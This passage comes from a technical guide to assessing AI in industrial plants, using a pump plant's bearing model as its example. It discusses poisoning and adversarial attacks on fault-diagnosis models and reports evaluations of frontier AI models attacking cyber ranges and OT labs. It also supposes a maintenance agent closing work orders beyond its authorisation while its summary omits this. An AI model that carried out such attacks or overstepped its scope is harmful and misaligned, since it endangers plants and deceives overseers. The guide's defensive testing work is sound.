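One of CISA's examples is a predictive maintenance system that can only read OT data. For this system, CISA recommends a statistical check for outliers in the predictions, a full audit trail and regular red teaming, in which friendly testers try to break the system. The outlier check would flag a sudden jump in a predicted score, but it would probably miss an attacker who kept a worn bearing's score steady and healthy, because most scores look like that.

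CISA also advises owners to keep refining their models with new OT data. This helps against drift, but each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. The pump plant should retrain only on records that someone has checked, and keep the previous model so that it can switch back to it.

### Experiments on fault-diagnosis models

*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024), a paper for the PSAM17 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, examines an AI system in development at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The system diagnoses abnormal conditions in a reactor and suggests actions to the operators. Chae, Kim and Koo worried that it could mislead operators by giving a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. They concentrated on small changes to the data because large ones might make operators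 suspicious.

The plan covered only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal numbers. It excluded white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, as "highly unlikely" for nuclear plant software. It included adversarial inputs, hidden-trigger poisoning and three defences. One defence, adversarial training, trains the model on the most damaging alterations within a permitted range. It does not guarantee resistance to alterations outside that range, so a bearing model trained to resist tiny changes could still fail when readings are halved.

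The paper reports no success rates for the attacks or the defences. Its only results come from a pilot analysis of which measurements influenced the diagnosis in three kinds of accident. For a loss of coolant, the influence was spread fairly evenly, with some local peaks. For a ruptured steam generator tube, it varied more over time. For an excessive demand for steam, one peak dominated, which the researchers saw as a particularly vulnerable point. The analysis is a sensible way to choose which sensors to protect first, but it doesn't show that an attack on them would work. The paper's conclusion that the study "highlighted the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis" goes further than its results.

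The system also has a separate module that checks for faulty or unfamiliar signals and tries to repair them before the diagnosis. The study focused on the diagnosis module and did not establish whether altered readings would get past this check, so an assessor should test the whole system.

Researchers have also examined other industrial models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) evaluated three neural networks on data from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a common benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on a model that looks for abnormal behaviour in a water system. Such studies can show that a type of model has a weakness, but their success rates are much harder to apply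 to a real plant, because changing numbers in a dataset is easier than changing them between a sensor and a model. At the pump plant, the historian's compression might erase a tiny alteration before it reached the model.

Thapa and colleagues find the same gap across AI security research, which often assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while plants run continuously on old equipment and use models that operators cannot inspect. Realistic examples of attacks are also scarce. Researchers often make them by scaling or slightly changing readings from steady operation, but these examples are of little use for studying an attack during a start-up. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks* (Bae, Shin and Lee, 2024) presents a method for nuclear plants when anomalous data is too scarce to train on.

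### Would an intruder bother to fool the model?

Some engineers doubt the danger of adversarial inputs because a plant's physics makes false readings hard to hide. Cross-checks that can expose a stuck gauge can also expose a false reading, so an attacker must alter several measurements consistently while the plant keeps changing. Yockey (2023), in a presentation on attacks against machine-learning models of reactors, adds that these attacks require considerable knowledge of the model, are hard to test in advance and can have effects the attacker didn't intend. Using several models, some of the whole plant and some of single components, can also limit the damage from an attack on one model.

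These obstacles hinder some attacks more than others. Yockey notes that false data can spread across models, so three models that read the same historian provide little protection if the historian's data is false. Physical cross-checks also help little with bearings, because an attacker who kept the vibration reading at last month's level might contradict only the technicians' handheld measurement.

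Attackers may also be able to learn about the model more easily than it seems. Yockey observes that most machine-learning models are stored unencrypted on local computers. An intruder who copies the file has the full knowledge of the model that Chae and colleagues thought an attacker was so unlikely to have, and can experiment on it in private. The assessor should assume that a capable attacker has the model unless the plant can show otherwise.

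Another objection is that an intruder with that much access has easier options. According to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*, a small British power plant shut down for four days in 2026 after an attack attributed to Iranian hackers. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks said that, if the reporting was correct, the attackers had reached a controller exposed to the internet. The government has not disclosed whether the attackers affected the controls directly or the operators disconnected the plant as a precaution, but neither would have required fooling an AI.

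This objection is persuasive for an attacker who already controls the pumps, but much weaker for one who has broken into the bearing model's supplier and has no access to the plant. That attacker may be unable to stop a pump, but could send an update that scores every bearing as healthy. Damage from a neglected bearing also looks like ordinary wear, which might appeal to somebody who wants to avoid an investigation. So for each row of the map, the team should ask what an attacker with that access could do if the AI did not exist. The difference the AI makes is the exposure it adds, and this deserves the most attention. The rest still needs fixing, but belongs to the plant's existing security work.

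### AI models that can attack

Estimates of the likelihood of cyber-attack have traditionally relied on the shortage of people who understand both computer networks and industrial equipment. AI models are making that shortage a less reliable protection.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "Cooling Tower", contains an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model could not complete the range. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. By May, a newer version had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for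 the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The range also had no active defenders, and the model began with access to the network.

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory that used real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm to imitate a factory. The models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals, and in one run they went from the network's edge to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Firewalls and network separation slowed them or blocked some actions, but the models often found another way. The findings are preliminary, and people had to approve every exploit and physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά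 συστήματα* (2026).

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

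That range contained office and research systems but no industrial controls. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and more money or human help could improve the models' results. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluations used different targets, so a supplier's description of its system as "hardened" is weak evidence that the system would resist an attack.

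The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. He cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

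For the pump plant, these results weaken any argument that an attack is unlikely because it would take rare expertise. They do much less to weaken an argument based on missing access, such as that a model can't log in to a handheld vibration meter with no network connection. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security company Frenos asked leading models to plan attacks on water and power systems. By Frenos's own count, about 90% of the plans were workable, but the models sometimes assumed access they didn't have.

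### Why an attack has no failure rate

If 200 similar pumps run for five years and ten bearings fail, the failure rate is ten in 1,000 pump-years, or 0.01 per pump per year. This estimate is useful because bearings wear through the same physical processes everywhere and observing them does not change how they fail.

The same calculation does not work for attacks. If the plant has had no known attack in ten years, the usual 95% upper confidence limit is about 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 attacks a year. That is too high to be reassuring, and it holds only if the threat stayed constant over the decade. Older records would not help, because attackers then had different tools and motives. Some intrusions also go unnoticed, so the true number of attacks may not be zero.

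National figures have similar problems. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in a year, and linked about 75% to states. Dividing 200 by the number of British plants would not give the pump plant's risk, because states choose targets for reasons that can change suddenly. The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology by 2028, but this judgement covers the whole country and doesn't estimate how often any one plant will be a target.

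Attackers also respond to defences. If a plant eliminates nine of ten equally common causes of missed detections, it removes 90% of the accidental risk, but an attacker with ten ways in may use the tenth after the plant closes the other nine. Similarly, two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together by chance about once in 10,000, but that figure does not apply if an intruder can disable both from one computer.

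Some security specialists would still prefer a rough probability to none, since a company has to decide how to divide its budget. An expert's estimate can help with that, as long as nobody later mistakes it for a measured rate and multiplies it by the bearing figures. For the plant's safety, it is more useful to assume that somebody will attempt an attack. The team can then ask what access the attacker would need, how many people have it, whether anyone would notice in time, and what would happen to the pumps. Friendly testers can answer some of these questions by experiment.

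On that basis, a false update from the supplier should rank near the top for the bearing model. An attacker would need no access to the plant, the update could hide wear in both pumps at once, and the monthly vibration round might come too late to catch it. The team should date the ranking and review it after a breach at the supplier, a new network connection or a marked improvement in what freely available AI models can do.

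## Testing how the AI behaves: missed faults, unfamiliar conditions and drift

Once the pump plant has corrected its sensor conversions and locked down the supplier's update channel, the bearing model receives accurate readings and runs the software the team approved. It can still score a failing bearing as healthy, and the team has to test the model itself to find out how often this happens and under what conditions.

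### What to measure

The team should set a pass mark for each behaviour attribute before it sees any results, because a disappointing number is easy to excuse afterwards. For the bearing model, the tests might look like this:

| Behaviour attribute | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | How many real faults does the model fail to report in time for maintenance? | Run records of failed bearings and count the misses for each fault type and severity |
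| False-alarm rate | How often does it report a fault in a sound bearing? | Run at least a year of records from bearings that technicians later found to be sound |
| Response outside the operating range | What does it do in conditions it was not built for? | Run records from other speeds and other machines, and faults that are absent from the training data |
| Sensitivity | Does a tiny change in the readings alter the verdict? | Add noise of the size the sensor normally produces, many times over |
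| Reliability of stated confidence | When it states 90% confidence, is it right 90% of the time? | Group the outputs by stated confidence and compare each group with the facts |
| Repeatability | Does the same input give the same output? | Replay the same records on the plant's own computer |
| Change after retraining | Which answers change? | Retrain several times and compare the versions case by case |
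| Drift | How fast does accuracy fall as the plant changes? | Train on older records and test on later ones |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold, the score at which the model warns the planner. The model might miss 1 of 20 failed bearings and raise 12 false alarms a year at one threshold, but miss 3 and raise only 2 at another. A supplier can make either figure look good by moving the threshold. Some suppliers instead quote the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates faulty from healthy cases across all thresholds (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) favour it over accuracy in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, partly because it does not depend on how common faults are. It is a good way to compare models, but the plant will run its model at one threshold and needs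 both error rates at that threshold.

Because faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real fault. Suppose the model scores both pumps every day and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy scores. The planner will get about seven false alarms a year. If a bearing fails once in every 100 pump-years, the two pumps will have one failure every 50 years on average, so the planner will see about 365 false alarms for each real fault.

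A model with a low overall miss rate can still miss many faults under some operating conditions. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes estimating the probability of failure separately for each range of inputs. If the bearing model misses 1 of 40 faults at full speed and 1 of 5 at half speed, its overall miss rate is 4.4%, which would be a poor guide for a plant about to run its pumps mostly at half speed. Five faults are too few to pin down the half-speed rate, and Valiaveedu would express that uncertainty as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible failure rates that narrows as results accumulate. Valiaveedu also distinguishes over-prediction from under-prediction, which matters when a model predicts how long a bearing will last, because over-prediction can leave a failing bearing in the pump and under-prediction can lead to a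 good one being replaced too early.

### Wrong answers that look right

Adelard's distinction between causes, pathologies and symptoms helps to sort the model's errors by how easily the planner could notice them. For the bearing model, some cases might be:

| Cause | Pathology | Symptom in use |
|---|---|---|
| The software replaces missing readings with the last value | The score freezes | Identical scores day after day |
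| Training left the model unstable near its threshold | The score jumps between healthy and worn | A flickering score on a steady pump |
| All the healthy records came from summer | The model treats cold weather as a fault | A cluster of false alarms in winter |
| The training records contain no electrical damage | The model scores that damage as healthy | None until the bearing fails |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous because the pump has a healthy score and sounds normal, so nothing prompts anybody to look into it. Adelard divides the handling of an error into stages, from a vague concern to explanation, control and correction, and the later stages normally depend on somebody having that concern.

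A tester can count errors that a planner would not notice, because the tester has records of bearings known to have failed. After deployment, the plant learns whether the model's assessment was right only when a technician opens a pump or a bearing seizes.

### The reactor pump study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its own trial of AI that monitors pumps. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) built two models to monitor the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. They used a full-scope training simulator in place of a real plant.

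The researchers ran the simulated reactor at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 measurements every second, which gave 14,878 time steps. They used expert judgement and plots of earlier runs to choose seven of the 46 as inputs: reactor power, and the flow rate, upper seal pressure and lower seal pressure of each of the two pumps.

One model, the anomaly detector, is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it only on normal operation, in short overlapping windows. Such a network rebuilds familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large gap between input and output suggests a fault. They measured the gap as the mean squared error,

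MSE = (1/N) × Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)²

where Xᵢ is an input, X̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it and N is the number of values. On normal operation the error averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061.

The other model, a classifier, names the fault. The researchers simulated six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. They ran each one 500 times, raising its severity from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and the malfunction always began five seconds in. They planned to train on 80% of the 3,000 runs and to split the rest equally between validation, which guides development, and testing. They gave the classifier no examples of a healthy pump, so it names a malfunction whatever data it receives and is useful only after the detector has flagged something.

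The classifier reached an accuracy of 99.92%. That figure cannot come from the 300 test runs alone, since a single error would lower the accuracy to 99.67%. It matches two errors in 2,400 training runs, although the report elsewhere gives the number of training runs as 2,700. The test runs were also similar to the training runs. A test run at 12.3% severity probably had close neighbours at 12.2% and 12.4% in the training set, with the same starting state and the same moment of onset.

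For the final test, the researchers combined the two models and simulated 27 one-hour runs, with malfunctions of 0.1% to 50% severity that began after 10 to 30 minutes. At first the detector raised an alarm whenever the error exceeded the highest value from its training data, and it flagged normal operation. This is to be expected because, if two four-hour stretches of normal operation are alike, there is an even chance that the second contains the higher peak.

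The researchers then doubled the threshold. The detector found the malfunction in all 27 runs, after 7.4 seconds on average, and the classifier identified it correctly each time. The 5th percentile of the detection times was 2.1 seconds and the 95th was 42.5 seconds.

These are good results for a feasibility study, but Villarreal and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate at the doubled threshold, which an assessor also needs. They also found that small malfunctions produce small errors, so a higher threshold makes minor faults harder to detect. All 27 runs began from the same simulated state as the training data, and their malfunction severities were all among the 500 levels in the classifier's data.

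#### The tube leak

The researchers then added a seventh malfunction, a leaking heat-exchanger tube, and trained a new classifier on all seven malfunctions using the same seven inputs. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak also affected how it learned the other six. The detector could not tell a reactor with the leak from a normal one.

Villarreal and colleagues attribute this to the inputs, which did not capture the effect of the leak. If a fault changes none of the inputs, any model will raise alarms equally often with or without it. Neither more training data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can help. The researchers had recorded 39 other measurements, but do not report whether any would have revealed the leak. In Adelard's terms, the cause was the choice of inputs, the pathology was the model's inability to detect the leak, and there was no symptom, because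 the error stayed at its normal level.

An assessor can look for this problem before anyone trains a model. For each fault on the hazard list, the team should ask which input would change, by how much and how soon. A bearing model that receives only vibration readings may do badly on a fault that first shows up as heat. If no input would change, the plant needs another sensor or has to record that the model does not cover that fault.

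The researchers name other gaps in their work. They introduced each malfunction all at once and are unsure how the classifier would respond to one that develops slowly, as most bearing wear does. They trained the detector only at full power and did not test it at reduced power. The simulated data was also cleaner than the noisy, irregular data they expect from a real plant.

### How many faults a test needs

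Had the 27 runs been 27 independent faults of the kind that a real plant will have, they would still prove less than a perfect score suggests. If a model's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent faults, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
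|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that misses one fault in 20 has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 faults in a test, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is perfect. If the model misses one fault during the test, the team needs 93 faults in total to be as confident that the miss rate is below 5%.

The bound also gets weaker when the team divides the faults by type. Suppose the 59 faults are 40 cases of damage to a bearing's outer ring, 15 of damage to its inner ring and 4 caused by bad grease. With no misses, the bounds are about 7% for the outer ring, 18% for the inner ring and 53% for grease. The model could miss half of all grease failures and still pass. The test gives no bound for types of fault it leaves out, such as the tube leak.

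The number of independent faults is n, not the number of recordings. A thousand recordings of one failing bearing count as one fault, because whatever makes that bearing easy or hard to recognise is present in all of them.

#### Where the faults can come from

At one failure per 100 pump-years, collecting 59 failures takes 5,900 pump-years. That would take almost 3,000 years with the plant's two pumps, but about six for a supplier that monitors 1,000 similar pumps, so it makes sense to ask the supplier for failure records. Good maintenance makes these records scarcer. When technicians replace a worn bearing in time, the record ends before the failure, and nobody learns how long the bearing would have lasted or whether the model's warning would have come early enough.

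Developers fill the gap with public data, deliberate damage and simulation. The conference paper *Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* notes that the popular public datasets come from test rigs on which researchers either damaged bearings by hand or overloaded them until they failed. A notch cut with a tool has clean edges and a known size, whereas real wear can involve several kinds of damage at once and grows while the load, temperature and grease are changing.

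Simulation can supply any number of faults, but they all share the simulator's simplifications. Adelard points out that even detailed models simplify, and that nobody can predict well how small differences in the data will affect a trained model. It would use simulated data to supplement other sources rather than replace them. Under the test-size formula, 299 simulated faults support a 1% bound on the miss rate inside the simulator. Only real faults can show how far that bound applies to the plant.

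### Inflated scores on public bearing data

A supplier of a bearing model may quote an accuracy of 99% or more on public data, but much of that accuracy can be an artefact of the test. Vieira and colleagues describe data leakage as a false link between the inputs and the correct answers that arises from how people collect, sample or prepare the data. One medical example is a model that "predicts" sepsis from the antibiotics the patient is already taking.

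In bearing data, leakage usually comes from how developers divide the recordings. Every bearing has its own vibration signature, even without a fault. If recordings of the same damaged bearing appear in both the training set and the test set, the model can recognise the bearing and repeat its label without having learned what damage looks like. Putting all recordings of a given bearing in the same set prevents this.

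Vieira and colleagues show the effect with a simulation of 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three features that carried weak information about faults and 48 that only identified individual bearings. The best possible rule based on the fault features is right 90.3% of the time. Logistic regression scored higher than that on new samples from the bearings used in training, which it could do only because it had memorised those bearings. On unseen bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression once the training data included at least four bearings. A developer who relied on the test with familiar bearings would therefore have chosen the worse model.

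The researchers also checked how 18 papers published in 2025 had divided their data. Eight split it at random, nine split it by operating condition (such as load), and one did not explain its method. Even a split by operating condition usually leaves the same bearings in both the training and test data. All 18 papers reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%.

Estimates of how much leakage inflates accuracy vary. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a study of six diagnosis methods on two datasets, found that accuracy differed by more than 40% depending on the split. In earlier work that Vieira and colleagues cite, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Splitting by bearing also leaves fewer bearings to learn from, which could lower the score on its own. Vieira and colleagues addressed this by keeping the trained model fixed and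 changing only the test set, and the leaky tests still gave inflated results. However, the creators of a dataset from Paderborn University in Germany reported 98.3% accuracy even with a strict split by bearing, though Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

Some datasets make a clean test impossible. The most widely used one, from Case Western Reserve University in the United States, has only one healthy bearing configuration. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) points out that any division of the healthy data therefore puts the same configuration in both the training and test sets.

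#### What changes between training and use

In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) used the Case Western and Paderborn data to measure how well models perform under different kinds of change. They scored each model by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results, giving each class equal weight. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score roughly 0.25 with four classes or 0.33 with three.

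| What changed between training and test | Best simpler model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Load and speed (Case Western) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| From artificial damage to damage from lifetime tests (Paderborn) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Operating condition (Paderborn) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Size of the fault (Case Western) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Individual bearing (Paderborn) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Measurement setup, including the sampling rate (Case Western) | 0.23 | 0.36 |

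The near-perfect result for load and speed comes from a test that, despite the benchmark's name, leaks data by the stricter standard of Vieira and colleagues. Knap and colleagues kept each recording entirely in the training set or the test set, but recordings of the same bearing at different loads appear in both.

The result for individual bearings is the most relevant to the pump plant, because after the next replacement the model will be monitoring bearings it has never seen. The scores on that test were not far above guessing. But the test set contained only four bearings, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the task is than of any particular model's miss rate.

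The poor result for the measurement setup may be partly avoidable. The researchers cut every recording into windows of 2,048 samples without first converting the recordings to a common sampling rate, so a window recorded at 48,000 samples a second covers a quarter of the time of one recorded at 12,000. A plant could make the same mistake when it replaces a sensor with one that samples at a different rate.

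An assessor should ask the supplier how many different bearings the test set contained, whether any of them also appeared in the training data, and how many had worn out naturally. If the supplier cannot answer, the quoted accuracy is not evidence of how the model will perform on new bearings.

### Unfamiliar conditions, small changes and stated confidence

A test of the operating range should include conditions the model is not meant to handle, since the plant will eventually produce some. For the pumps, the team could use recordings from start-up, from a pump running half empty, and from a machine of another type. It could also leave one kind of fault out of the training data and see how the model scores it. The best response is "unknown" or a warning, and the worst is a healthy score, because the planner cannot distinguish it from the score of a healthy pump.

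The team should not assume that the model will detect unfamiliar data by itself. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting it, and notes that some make the model's ordinary predictions less accurate. A separate monitor might help, but the assessor has to test that safeguard too.

Sensitivity tests check for instability within the normal range. If the vibration sensor is accurate to within 2%, the team can vary the readings in each test record at random within 2% and repeat this 100 times. The verdict should rarely change unless the bearing is close to the threshold. Adelard warns that an unstable model's outputs can oscillate when the signal is constant apart from noise. Because the changes are random, this test provides little evidence of resistance to a deliberate attack.

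Repeatability is easier to check. If a deterministic model returns different scores for the same file, something in the set-up is wrong. If the plant uses a language model, the team should send it the same request many times and count how often the advice changes.

Stated confidence needs more care. The reactor pump classifier produces its output with a function called softmax, which turns the network's internal values z₁ to z₆ into shares that add up to one:

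shareᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₆))

All six shares belong to malfunctions, with no share for "none of these". The classifier therefore divides 100% among the six faults even when the pump is healthy, and it may assign most of that to one of them. The shares can still be used to rank the six faults against each other.

Confidence can also be accurate on average but useless for safety. Suppose the bearing model marks 1,000 bearings "healthy, 99% confident", and 990 of them are healthy. The stated confidence is right, but the other ten bearings are failing. If those were the only failing bearings in the test, the model missed every one. The team should therefore check confidence separately for faulty bearings, and for each type of fault where there are enough cases.

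### Retraining

When developers retrain a model, a better overall score can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 57 of 59 faults, but the old one misses two inner-ring faults and the new one misses two grease failures. A safeguard chosen to cover the inner-ring faults may not catch the grease failures. The team should therefore compare the two versions fault by fault.

Chance also affects retraining, because neural networks start from random numbers, controlled by a setting called the seed. When Knap and colleagues repeated their neural-network runs with three seeds, some scores varied by up to 5% with nothing else changed. The averages over three seeds were never higher than their original single-run scores. If a developer trains ten versions and reports the best, its score is partly due to luck, so an assessor should ask how many versions the developer trained.

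Each new version also makes the test data slightly less reliable. If developers adjust the model after every failed test, they gradually fit it to the test records without ever training on them. The team should withhold some recorded failures from the developers and use them only to test a version that the plant intends to install.

For models that keep learning in service, Valiaveedu recommends comparing the model's behaviour after each adjustment with its initial behaviour. Comparing each version only with the one before it would let small changes add up. Twelve monthly updates that each lower the miss threshold slightly could all pass a check against the previous month, even though the model at the end of the year behaves quite differently from the one the assessor approved.

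### Drift

A model's performance can also decline even if the model itself doesn't change. Adelard lists causes ranging from large changes in how a plant operates to slow ones such as ageing sensors. Training a model on a wider range of conditions may help it cope with later changes but make it less accurate at first.

Suppose the healthy duty pump's average daily vibration was 2.0 mm/s in the training records, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The plant then starts running the pump more slowly, and the average falls to 1.8. On any single day, 1.8 is an ordinary reading. Over 30 independent days, however, the average should vary by only about 0.2 ÷ √30 = 0.037 mm/s. The drop of 0.2 is more than five times that, so a simple comparison of monthly averages would reveal the change. Real days are not independent, because a warm week or a long production run affects several in a row. If the 30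 days carry only as much information as six independent ones, the drop is only about 2.4 times the expected variation, which suggests a change but doesn't clearly show one.

This check only detects that the inputs have changed. The lower speed could leave the model as accurate as before, or it could make worn bearings vibrate less and delay the warning. The team has to test the model on faults at the new speed to find out which.

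Accuracy can also fall when the inputs look the same. If a new supplier's bearings seize ten days after their vibration starts to rise, instead of three weeks like the old ones, the readings from healthy pumps will not change. The difference would appear only when bearings start to fail, and at one failure in 50 years the plant would wait a very long time to see enough failures. Technicians can gather evidence faster if they record the bearing's condition every time they open a pump and compare it with the model's latest score.

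Drift is easy to confuse with wear, since both can appear as a slow change in vibration. If average vibration rises because a bearing is wearing out, and developers respond by retraining the model on recent records, they will teach it that a worn bearing is normal. Somebody should inspect the bearing before its records go into the training set.

Before installation, the team can estimate how quickly a model's performance will decline by training it on older records and testing it on newer ones, for example training on the first three years and testing on the fourth and fifth. A random split would hide the decline because the model would learn from the same months on which it is tested. Published bearing benchmarks are of limited help. Knap and colleagues list sensor ageing and long-term drift among the conditions that theirs does not yet cover. Their best score in the operating-condition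 test, 0.54, shows how much a single sudden change can reduce performance, but it does not measure how a model declines over several years in a working plant.

### Agents that exceed their scope

An AI agent is a program in which a general-purpose model plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software. Testing an agent requires one more behaviour attribute, whether it does only what people have authorised it to do. This attribute hardly applies to the bearing model, which can only return a score.

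Suppose the pump plant asks an agent to clear the backlog of overdue maintenance jobs. The agent may read the historian and draft work orders but not close them, even though closing them would clear the backlog fastest. Adelard warns that written goals for autonomous systems are very prone to omissions of this kind, where any human reader would know what the author meant but the wording also allows something else. It also doubts that anyone could list all of a fully autonomous system's possible actions in advance.

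The developer of the underlying model may have tested for this tendency before release, so the team should ask the supplier which model the agent runs on and what any such tests found. But tests done outside a plant would not measure how often a maintenance agent behaves this way.

The team can run its own test in a copy of the maintenance system. It should give the agent realistic jobs, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and log every action, because the agent's summary may omit a forbidden one. An attempt to take the shortcut should count as a failure even if the software blocks it. The jobs need to vary, since repeating one job 59 times gives little evidence of how the agent will behave on a different one.

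If the agent stays within its scope in 59 varied and independent jobs, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 5%. At 20 jobs a day, that would be one violation a day. After 299 jobs without a violation, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or one violation every five days. Neither result would justify giving the agent an account that can close work orders.

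## Checking whether a safeguard or a person would catch the error

Tests of the bearing model can show how often it misses a worn bearing, but not whether anything at the plant would prevent the resulting damage. Listing the safeguards, such as the standby pump, the monthly vibration round and the high-temperature trip, does not show that any of them would work against this error. For each one, the team has to find out whether it detects the error or its effects, whether it acts in time, and whether the cause of the AI's mistake could also disable the safeguard.

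| Safeguard | What it detects | Whether it acts in time | What it may share with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vibration alarm | Strong vibration, but not damage that first appears as heat | Only if its limit leaves a week to get a spare | The sensor, or the technician who calibrates both sensors |
| Monthly vibration round | Wear that exists on the day of the visit | Often not | The technicians' knowledge of the model's score |
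| Planner's review | Odd or missing scores, but not the wear itself | By the next weekday | All of its information |
| Standby pump | Loss of the duty pump | If it starts before the process overheats | The batch of grease, and the model that scores both pumps |
| High-temperature trip | Heat, whatever the cause | If it acts before the heat does damage | Ideally nothing |

The monthly round could easily fail to catch a worn bearing in time to replace it. Suppose a technician with a handheld meter can detect wear three weeks before a bearing seizes, and a spare takes a week to arrive. The visit then has to fall within the first two of those weeks. With one visit every 30 days, the chance of that is 14 ÷ 30, or 47%. If bearings from a new supplier seize ten days after the wear becomes measurable, the visit has to fall within the first three days, and the chance drops to 10%. Weekly visits would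 raise these chances to 100% and 43%.

The standby pump and the trip respond only to the effects of a bad score, so they can limit the harm but cannot save the duty pump. Technicians should test them as installed, because the independent high-level switch at Buncefield was in place but could not work because its padlock was missing. To test the trip, they could heat the sensor itself, confirm that the process shuts down and time the delay. The team can then compare that delay with how long the process takes to become dangerous without cooling.

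### Automatic monitors

A company can also add software that monitors the AI. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, one each for the model's environment, internal state and outputs.

An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the operating range. For the pumps, it could withhold the score whenever the speed or load falls outside the limits in the training records. This only requires comparing numbers. Adelard gives a harder example, an image-recognition system designed for certain lighting conditions, where software may be unable to tell whether a photograph meets them. The company could then define a narrower range that software can check, or install more lights. For the pumps, the monitor would miss electrical damage to a bearing even with a narrower range, because the speed and load would look normal.

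Some monitors try to recognise unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. Adelard is cautious about these detectors partly because they all assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in operation. If the training records wrongly include worn bearings among the healthy ones, a detector built from them will treat wear as familiar.

A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Developers might train the model to produce a confidence value, or alter its input slightly to see whether the output stays the same. But the monitor depends on the model it checks, so it shares many of the model's weaknesses. Adelard also warns that a confidence value is not a probability. If the model outputs "98% healthy", the assessor cannot enter 2% as the chance that the bearing is failing. A low value may still be a good reason to send a technician,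 though a high one is a poor reason to skip the inspection.

A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against limits that engineers know to be safe. This works best when the AI controls equipment. For example, a monitor could reject any command to close a cooling valve too far. It is less useful for the bearing model, because "healthy" is always an acceptable output. The monitor can catch a frozen score, an impossible value or a sudden improvement without a repair, but not a plausible score that misses a fault. A limit on the decision may help more, such as requiring a service every two years whatever the score, although a bearing might still fail between services.

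The team should test a monitor on the faults that the model misses. Suppose the model misses 6 of 60 recorded faults. A monitor that flags 50 of the 60, but only one of those 6, catches just one fault that the model doesn't.

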